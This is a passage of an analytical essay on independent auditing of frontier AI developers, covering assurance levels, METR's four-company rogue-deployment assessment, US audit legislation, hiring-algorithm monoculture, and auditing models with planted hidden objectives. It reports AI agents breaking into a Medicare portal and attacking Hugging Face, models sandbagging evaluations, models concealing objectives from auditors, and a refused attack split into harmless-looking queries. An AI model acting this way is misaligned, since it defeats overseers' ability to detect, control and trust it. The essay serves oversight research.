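Publishing more information would help only up to a point. A full description of a developer's safeguards would also help people who want to get around them, and few readers could interpret the details. Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less useful over time, because developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use and more capable models may deliberately underperform in tests.

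The developer's own staff can see everything, but they have reasons to be lenient. A safety team facing a release date may narrow its tests or sign off early, and close colleagues may stop voicing doubts. Outside testers from government institutes in the US and the UK have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers had missed, which the developers then fixed. Those institutes mainly tested models, though, so their success is weaker evidence for auditing whole companies.

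Independent audits could also have commercial benefits. Thousands of customers could rely on one trusted audit instead of each investigating the model, and insurers could use the findings to price risks that some of them now refuse to cover. These benefits depend on most developers taking part. If only the careful ones pay for audits, they bear a cost that their less careful competitors avoid.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the auditing. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and that a government that did all the auditing would hold too much power over AI. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and penalise negligent ones. The argument about power seems stronger than the one about recruitment, since private auditors have to hire from the same small pool of specialists.

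Several contributors to the paper work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. The proposal covers only companies that develop frontier models without releasing the weights, so the hiring vendor and the employer would need separate audits. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms such as emotional dependence on AI, but not structural risks such as a gradual loss of skills across society.

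### Four abstraction errors

An auditor's findings can all be correct and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, the mistake of treating a part as enough to judge the whole. For example, an auditor might examine the company that supplies the hiring vendor's language model and find its public chatbot well controlled, but that finding alone isn't enough to judge the company.

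The company will also have models that the public never sees, such as research versions, internal tools with wide permissions and custom versions for single customers. An auditor who examines only the flagship product will miss these models, a problem called "portfolio blindness". The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one, so even a thorough audit of the public models could have missed the danger.

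Configuration drift, a change to the system's set-up after the audit, causes a different error. For example, if the company connects the chatbot to a web browser a week later, the chatbot could read a page containing an attacker's hidden instructions. This danger did not exist in the version the auditor tested.

Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model might refuse to plan a break-in to a company's network but answer harmless-looking questions about the network's software, an error message and a login script. An agent that sent the model these questions one at a time could assemble the answers into an attack. Auditing only the model can also overstate the risk, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

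The fourth error concerns security. The chatbot may have good login checks, rate limits and abuse monitoring while the company keeps the model's weights on a poorly protected research server, where a thief could bypass all these measures. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

To avoid these errors, auditors would combine evidence about computing hardware, governance, and models and systems. Hardware evidence can help reveal training runs that the company never mentioned, because those runs still use chips. If the company cannot explain what its chips were doing, it may have a model that the auditor has not seen or it may simply keep poor records, and either would matter to the audit.

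### The AI Assurance Levels

Few audits will cover all of this, so readers need to know how much confidence each one justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The readiness column gives their January 2026 estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, including their written reasoning; option to turn filters off; some internal information about the audited system | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
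| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; confirming that the audited model is the deployed one; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing accounts; any process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
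| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Hardware checks; several independent audit teams; attacks on the monitoring system itself | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Suppose the company claims that it has never trained a large model without a safety review. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has to take the company's word for this. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but cannot rule out undisclosed models, abilities that take skill to draw out, or deliberate concealment. The auditor could therefore report that the audited model had a review, but not that every model did.

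At AAL-2, the auditor could pick several training runs from the logs, look for each run's review, and ask the staff involved whether they could have stopped the run. This can expose carelessness, rules that people ignore, and selective reporting of good test results. It cannot rule out problems outside the sample or a training run that someone left out of the logs.

An auditor at AAL-3 would also compare the logs with the computing accounts. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, would take about 3% of that capacity. If the accounts covered 95% of the year's computing, the other 5% could hide such a run, so the auditor would need more complete accounts or other evidence. With good accounts, an AAL-3 audit can rule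 out most concealment, but not compromised hardware or sophisticated deception in which the company tampers with the monitoring.

AAL-4 is meant to exclude even that. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat. The auditors could detect fairly small hidden training runs, but they could not exclude an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

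Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as very uncertain. A leading developer could afford the audits even if they cost several times more, so it might worry more about exposing its secrets and taking up its staff's time.

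One weakness of the scale is that each level combines duration, access and methods. An audit may meet the AAL-2 standard on one of these and only the AAL-1 standard on another.

### METR's trial with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of company-level assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

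Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw "chains of thought" that a model writes while working towards an answer. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones. It also drew on published documents and an exercise, begun separately by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which embedded testers looked for weaknesses.

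METR organised the evidence under means (the harmful actions agents could carry out), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

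OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. The attack gives some support to METR's concern about agents acting beyond their permissions, but it was not a clear case of a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself as part of a test.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. They did have considerable influence over what went into it:

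- They approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and could redact or anonymise details about themselves.
- METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- Until a company had approved some of its non-public information for the report, it could leave without any public notice.
- All four received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

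METR also says that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that the companies changed them. But readers could not tell a company that quietly withdrew from one that never joined, so the published results could favour companies that expected to do well.

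METR's exercise fits best at AAL-1. Access to chains of thought is part of that level, the assessment window lasted only four weeks, and much of the evidence about safeguards came from the companies. At AAL-2, auditors would rely mainly on direct evidence gathered over months. They would also repeat some of the companies' internal tests and compare written policies with actual decisions, neither of which appears in METR's executive summary. The exercise did have a wider scope than AAL-1 usually has, because METR looked at how each company used AI internally rather than at one product. But it examined only one kind of risk, so a good result would not show that a company protects its weights or prevents customers from misusing its models.

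### Who requires or licenses audits

METR's four participants took part voluntarily. Lawmakers have begun to make audits mandatory, or at least to regulate who may call themselves an auditor.

| Measure | What it does about audits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual audits of frontier developers | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Creates state-certified "independent verification organisations" | Signed in September 2026; certification due by January 2028 |
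| California AB 1405 | Requires auditors to register before they audit compliance with state law on AI | Signed in September 2026; mandatory from January 2029 |
| White House Accord | Commits companies to an external auditor | Voluntary; six companies signed in September 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Would require independent audits and license those who carry them out | Bill under revision |

A draft of SB-53, California's law on frontier safety frameworks, would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

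The two new California laws do not require frontier developers to be audited either. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm, which gives companies some reason to pay for one. Under AB 1405, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Registration covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an open-ended risk assessment like METR's might not be covered.

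The White House Accord is much looser, and a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the meeting as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight.

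### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent organisation would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI supports this requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

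Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of writing one testing method into law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

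*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which improves the prospects for a stricter bill. But if the current bill has not become law when the old Congress ends, it expires and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

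### What California's experts recommended

California may act sooner. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations on several stronger measures, including on-site auditors at frontier developers. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with four outside experts and the state's emergency services office.

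The report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testing and verification be mandatory throughout training, development and deployment. Auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies would no longer choose their own.

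UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that auditors would give state regulators their findings without redactions. This would be a significant change from METR's trial, in which each company could remove details about itself. Companies could still keep secrets from the public.

Other recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations are not binding, but legislators could propose bills from 7 December. CalMatters notes that the report deals only with catastrophic risks. Under these proposals, a vendor whose hiring model discriminated against women would not face an audit.

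### Too few qualified auditors

These plans require enough people to do the work. Suppose the twelve companies that had published frontier safety frameworks each had one four-month AAL-2 audit a year, plus three one-month reviews of new models. That would take 84 team-months a year, or seven teams working year-round.

Even seven teams could be hard to staff, because each would need expertise in model testing, safety, security and governance, and few people have had a chance to practise. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access to frontier models as ordinary users. California will also need auditors for other laws, including one that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots.

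Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations. An organisation that waits for the criteria before hiring would have only eight months before 2028, when California's certification deadline falls and Illinois's audits begin.

Computing may also cost more than the early estimates allowed. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire AAL-1 audit. The comparison is rough, because investigating an attack is a different task from an audit, but an auditor paying for this much computing on that budget would have little left for staff.

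Auditors also lack agreed standards for what counts as an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would make this problem more pressing, because a verifier would have to judge whether a company's protocols bring catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An AAL-1 auditor could not responsibly make that judgement about a whole company, and even an AAL-2 auditor would have to assume that the company was not actively deceiving them.

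Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialisms, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the financial auditors of US public companies. Such a body could withdraw accreditation from weak auditors, but it would also need its own specialists. Lawmakers could reduce the immediate shortage by requiring AAL-1 first, then AAL-2 for only the most advanced developers once enough teams have qualified. They would then have to tell the public that these first audits cannot rule out deliberate concealment.

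## The objection that audits and company controls miss wider social effects

Some critics think that even a perfect audit of every company would miss important harms, because these come from how rules, technology and social conditions interact. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) argues that a company can eliminate thousands of jobs without an auditor finding any fault, because it has met every requirement of the EU AI Act. If many companies do this at once, wages fall, people spend less, and governments collect less of the tax that pays for retraining.

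Kandasamy doubts that better guidelines would help, because the existing ones assume that society will be fine if each system behaves well. He thinks this assumption fails for job losses because many compliant systems affect the same labour market, the damage may appear suddenly once enough companies have automated, and people who leave a job lose skills that they may not regain.

The objection combines four arguments of unequal strength: audits examine too small a unit, responsibility gets lost along supply chains, rules and technology keep changing each other, and the people affected do not choose the criteria.

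### Too small a unit

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) is about researchers who try to make software fair, but much of its argument applies to auditors too. It describes five "traps" that people can fall into when they consider a technology apart from the society in which it operates.

The framing trap is to test the model but not what people do with its output. A hiring model might score older women fairly while recruiters ignore those scores. The portability trap is to move a system to a setting it does not suit, for instance by using a warehouse hiring model to select nurses. The formalism trap is to treat a metric such as the impact ratio as the whole meaning of fairness. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new system changes behaviour, for instance if recruiters stop reading the applications it rejects. The solutionism trap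 is to assume that the answer must be software.

Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary to include people as well as technology. A good auditor can already do much of this. Ema and colleagues, for example, would check whether recruiters take over when the hiring system cannot decide. Safety auditors also look beyond the technology. Mökander, citing the engineer Nancy Leveson, reports that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than broken components. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), which tests the NIST framework from the standpoint of different roles in an organisation, also treats the "system-in-use" as the thing to govern, not just the model.

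All these wider units, and the company-wide audit meant to prevent abstraction errors, are still confined to one organisation. The critics' argument is stronger for harms that appear only when someone compares organisations.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and a million qualified people apply to all ten. The number rejected by all ten depends on how many different models the employers use. The table assumes that different models make independent errors and that a shared model gives an applicant the same answer every time.

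| Models in use | Chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant | People rejected everywhere, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, one per employer | About 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Five, each shared by two employers | About 1 in 3,000 | 320 |
| Two, each shared by five employers | 1 in 25 | 40,000 |
| One, shared by all | 1 in 5 | 200,000 |

In every row, each employer's audit shows that it wrongly rejected 20% of qualified applicants, and the average applicant gets two wrongful rejections. But when all ten employers share one model, a fifth of the applicants are wrongly rejected by all ten, and the rest by none.

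Researchers call the widespread use of the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". They call it "outcome homogenisation" when this causes the same people to succeed or fail everywhere.

### Four million real applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested this on records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of current employees to determine whether to recommend them. Employers were likely to reject applicants the model did not recommend.

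Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, got no recommendation. A much larger group, 35,712 people, applied to four positions, and 10% of them were rejected for all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions were independent, roughly 3% of people would be rejected for all four. This estimate is crude because rejection rates vary between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rates and still found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain, whatever the number of applications.

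Shared models explain little of this. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same games. Pymetrics also stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly in January could still be rejected because of those results in November.

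The data do not show how many of these rejections were mistakes, because the study had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. A weak candidate would be rejected everywhere even if every employer judged independently. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere matched the number expected by chance. This comparison is of limited help because the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject.

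The researchers also had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people do not apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to jobs that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

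### Whether a shared model puts more people out of work

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the best reply to the worry about monoculture. If there are 100 jobs and 120 applicants, 20 people will be left without a job whether employers use one model or many. Even when employers share a ranking, some applicants rejected by the first employer can still be hired, because its runner-up is the next employer's first choice.

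In the ten-employer example, the shared model rejects the same 200,000 people at every screening, and an employer's own audit cannot detect this. These rejections do not add 200,000 people to the unemployed, since other applicants fill the jobs.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared model may leave different people jobless, but doubt that it is more likely than a mixture of models to shut out a whole group, such as one race. If every available model were extremely biased against some group, sharing one would guarantee that a group got no jobs. If no model were that biased, sharing one would guarantee that no group was shut out, while a mixture could still shut one out by accident. They also doubt that the same people would stay unemployed year after year, because a decent model would respond to new qualifications and experience. The pymetrics case suggests that a model can be slow to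 respond, at least within a year.

They find another objection more persuasive, that a shared model wastes information. It draws on earlier work by Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg, who imagine two firms that hire one person each, using either their own algorithms or a shared one that is somewhat more accurate. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two people they hire would be better on average if both firms used their own, because two independent assessments contain more information than one assessment used twice.

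An audit of either firm would correctly find that the shared algorithm is more accurate than the firm's own. But if both firms follow their audits and adopt it, both could be worse off on average. The argument about small units therefore holds even if monoculture causes no unemployment. Combining many algorithms into one might recover the lost information, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

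### Responsibility along the supply chain

Pymetrics also shows how several companies can share responsibility for one decision. The employer chose at least 50 current employees as examples of success. Pymetrics designed the games and trained the model, and the employer's hiring managers decided what to do with its recommendations. If the model recommended against too many Black applicants, the cause could be the employer's choice of employees, the games, or the other players pymetrics compared those employees with. An auditor who examined only one company might find that it had done its part properly.

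This argument has a fairly good answer when the companies are known and have contracts with each other. Auditors can examine each layer and pass on the results, as Mökander and colleagues proposed for language models. Brundage and colleagues deliberately start with the frontier developer at the top of the chain, because a safety improvement there benefits every product built on the model. In their view, an audit of a company further down is fully credible only if the frontier model it uses has also been audited. Their proposal covers only the frontier developer, but other auditors could cover the rest of the chain.

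The answer works less well where nobody is in charge. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own AI agents. The agents can get new abilities, called skills, from a public registry that held more than 10,700, and can meet other people's agents on a social network. One attack involved 1,184 malicious skills. An auditor could examine the registry, but a skill's author, the person running an agent that uses it and the owner of another agent it meets may have no contract with one another and may live in different countries.

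### Rules and technology change each other

An auditor needs fixed criteria, but companies build their products to meet those criteria. Pymetrics, for example, accepted the four-fifths rule as the relevant standard and tried to remove bias from each model before release. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

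The result of an audit then depends on whether the auditor applies the rule to all positions together or to each one separately. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the rule's 0.80 threshold. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, in line with US guidelines. About 11% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of applications from Black people. The researchers note that the official guidance for New York City's bias-audit law appears to merge a vendor's data from all its customers. A vendor that followed this guidance could pass even if many individual positions failed.

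This is good evidence that a rule shaped a product, but it does not show that the rule made things worse, since nobody knows what the models would have done without it. Requiring results for each position would also easily fix the calculation.

Organisations also shape rules. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on how employers gave vague civil rights laws their practical meaning. The same could happen with the EU AI Act, which requires "sufficiently representative" data without giving a number. If most vendors settle on the same convenient test, auditors and courts may come to treat it as what the law requires.

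Applicants also adapt to hiring models. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the worry that if all employers use the same model, an applicant who learns to game it gains an advantage with every employer. They point out that applicants can also learn to game a model used by only one employer, and that averaging several models would make gaming less rewarding.

Even Kandasamy's proposed remedy has this problem. He combines people's control over their lives, their wellbeing and economic stability into a single score that governments could monitor. When AI agents in a simulation learned to maximise the score, they settled on a lot of automation and little redistribution, which satisfied the formula but defeated its purpose. He concludes that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately. His simulation is much simpler than an economy, but it shows how a measure of wider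 effects could go wrong in the same way as a narrow one.

Regularly revising the criteria would answer part of this argument. But an auditor who works from a fixed list of criteria can report only whether a company met them, so someone else has to notice when the criteria themselves cause problems.

### Who chooses the criteria

The choice of criteria matters most when measures conflict. In the earlier example of 600 applicants, the hiring system had equal error rates for men and women but failed the four-fifths rule. The vendor might prefer to report error rates, while a woman it rejected might care more about the impact ratio but has no vote on which measure is used. Raji and colleagues would bring members of marginalised groups into the early review, and Kim and colleagues would interview people from affected communities, but in both cases the people who run the assessment could still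 decide against the views they hear.

Gaikwad and colleagues studied what people can do about AI that governments use. For any policy, they ask who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct a mistake. A policy that addresses only the first two lets the state monitor its own systems but gives the person no way to complain or get a mistake corrected.

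They found this pattern in North Carolina. Under the state's Responsible Use Framework, agencies should notify people whom AI may affect, but the framework also states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to send the notice, its managers can object, but the affected person cannot use the framework to compel the agency to send it. Procedures for challenging and correcting decisions involving the state's own AI were still only recommendations, though each had an owner and a date.

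US federal policy shows how easily such protections can be removed. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to offer notice, a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeals, human oversight and the agencies' inventories of AI systems, but dropped notice and the opt-out. People may struggle to appeal if they aren't told that AI was involved.

This evidence concerns governments rather than private companies. The researchers interviewed nine members of the council that advised North Carolina on AI, not people who had tried to contest a decision. But the same four questions apply to the hiring vendor. A bias audit may show which groups do worse and by how much, without giving a rejected applicant anywhere to complain.

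### What reviews of governance frameworks found missing

Reviews of AI governance frameworks support parts of the objection, though several were almost certain to do so. *Responsible AI Governance* (Batool, Zowghi and Bano, 2024) reviewed 61 academic papers published between 2013 and 2023 and checked whether each one said who should govern AI, what they should govern, when and how. Only five answered all four questions. More of the proposed solutions applied to organisations than to teams, industries, nations or the international level. The search method is clear enough to repeat, but most of the papers contained no empirical research, and the review's coverage ends before many current laws and company frameworks appeared.

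Kandasamy compared 32 laws, standards and company policies and found that none set an enforceable numerical limit on harm to the wider economy. This finding may well be correct, but he was looking for the kind of limit he wanted to propose. He also surveyed only AI governance documents. Governments mostly deal with unemployment and inequality through taxes, benefits and labour law, so the lack of a limit in the EU AI Act does not mean that nobody is responsible for the problem.

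Kandasamy's evidence that the damage has begun is also mixed. US layoffs that employers attributed to AI rose from 4,247 in 2023 to 54,836 in 2025, but he accepts that these are a small part of all job losses. He also uses an index of prosperity that adjusts for inequality, which has fallen further behind GDP per person since 2022. The index takes GDP figures already adjusted for inflation and divides them by consumer prices, so high inflation would widen the gap even if inequality stayed the same. He defends this choice in a companion paper, but the index is weak evidence about AI.

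Ruan used the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of the functions that every lasting society must perform. He compared five governance frameworks with 16 such functions and concluded that even if everyone adopted all five, agents on the open internet would still lack a working set of institutions. He then broke the functions into 64 yes-or-no items and found at most 19% of them in OpenClaw, though the figure ranged from 17% to 30% depending on how strictly he judged. These figures mean little to anyone who doubts the theory. All five frameworks lack "kinship and socialization", for example, and it is not obvious that software agents need it. His finding that nothing coordinates OpenClaw's separate institutions is more useful, because it depends less on Parsons.

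Gaikwad and colleagues' review is the most convincing of the 2026 papers. It covers 49 documents from 19 states and records whether each provision is binding and whether a person can invoke it. An AI model helped sort the provisions, and people reviewed its work. Anyone can check a finding such as "this notice creates no right" against the text, though the detailed results come from only one state. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) goes further by proposing maps of society's dependence on particular AI providers, but these are only ideas so far.

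Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue instead that systems discriminate mainly because no process required anyone to test for fairness before release. If they are right, attention to society-wide effects could distract from basic controls that many companies still lack. Their firm sells audits, however, and they base the claim on experience rather than a count of incidents.

### Replies from defenders of auditing

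Defenders of auditing can reply that they never promised to deal with wider social effects. Brundage and colleagues state that structural risks are "not within our design focus or listed risks for this framework". Their examples include the gradual loss of skills, economic transformation, and a society so dependent on AI that power cuts become more dangerous. They do not oppose audits of such risks, and they say that companies could be required to publish information about them. They also describe auditing as a complement to regulation, so a legislature that adopted their proposal would still need an employment policy.

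They checked their list of risks against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every case except those that involved no frontier AI or caused no very significant harm. This is reassuring about accidents and misuse, but an incident database records only events that someone noticed. For example, if ten employers reject the same person, each rejection looks ordinary and nobody files a report.

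A narrow mandate is also easier to enforce. An auditor can establish that a vendor skipped a required test, and a regulator can fine the vendor for it. Establishing what share of a city's unemployment the vendor caused would be far harder. Brundage and colleagues limit their audits to harms they can link directly to something a company did or failed to do, which gives the company a clear idea of what to change.

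Private auditors also lack the authority to settle political questions. Voters and their representatives should decide, for example, how many jobs a country gives up for cheaper services. Kandasamy would probably agree, since he wants public limits written into laws such as the EU AI Act.

These replies defend audits against the charge that they fail at their own job, but leave much of the objection unanswered. The argument about small units still holds, because separate company audits, however many there are, will not reveal that the same people fail everywhere. That is a reason to have someone else look across companies, and to stop officials from treating a clean audit as proof that society is unharmed. The supply-chain argument is weaker wherever auditors can follow the contracts from one company to the next, and holds mainly for open networks like OpenClaw. The argument about rules and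 technology still supports revising criteria often, using evidence from outside the audits.

The reply about authority strengthens the fourth argument. If a private auditor has no right to settle political questions, neither does a hiring vendor that picks a fairness measure its product passes. Lawmakers could choose the measure after hearing from applicants and employers, and give rejected applicants a right to challenge the result. Auditors could then check the vendor against that measure rather than one the vendor chose.

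## Whether auditors can find what is wrong

Even when lawmakers have settled the measure, an auditor can try only a tiny share of the inputs a system will receive in use. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests on the hiring model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%, which allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so the auditor would need about three million clean tests to show with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in a million uses.

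This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 50 applications and made 20 slight variations of each, the variations would probably pass or fail together. In the worst case, the 1,000 tests would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 6%.

The tests must also resemble real use. If 5% of real applicants have foreign qualifications and the test set contains none of them, the model could pass 1,000 tests without an error and still be wrong about every one of these applicants. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

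Besides testing random samples, auditors search for faults by guessing where a model is likely to go wrong. This works better than sampling for faults with rare triggers. If a model misbehaves towards only one user in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 users will include no affected user about nine times in ten. But if a targeted search finds nothing, auditors cannot report a margin of error. The value of the search depends on the searcher's skill, which researchers measure by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

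### Searching for planted faults

In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit systematic errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. According to a later Anthropic study, four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

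People cannot repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Anthropic gave the same challenge to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success, and auditors who can only question the model don't have them.

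A second agent had an easier task. Researchers named a behaviour, and the agent built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Auditors do much better when they know what to look for, which is a good reason to give them incident reports and the developer's list of suspected faults. These figures may be somewhat too high, at least for the hidden objective, because Anthropic developed and scored the agent on the same challenge.

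*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open-weight language model. They used two methods of planting and two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were obvious. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appeared only in certain conversations.

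An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts for the model to write the user's side | 53.2% |
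| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an existing auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote the varied inputs in the three most successful methods. When the agent had to write its own, it did no better than with ordinary chat. It never asked the model to continue a text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. Some tools made results worse by creating false leads. For instance, the models adjusted for honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

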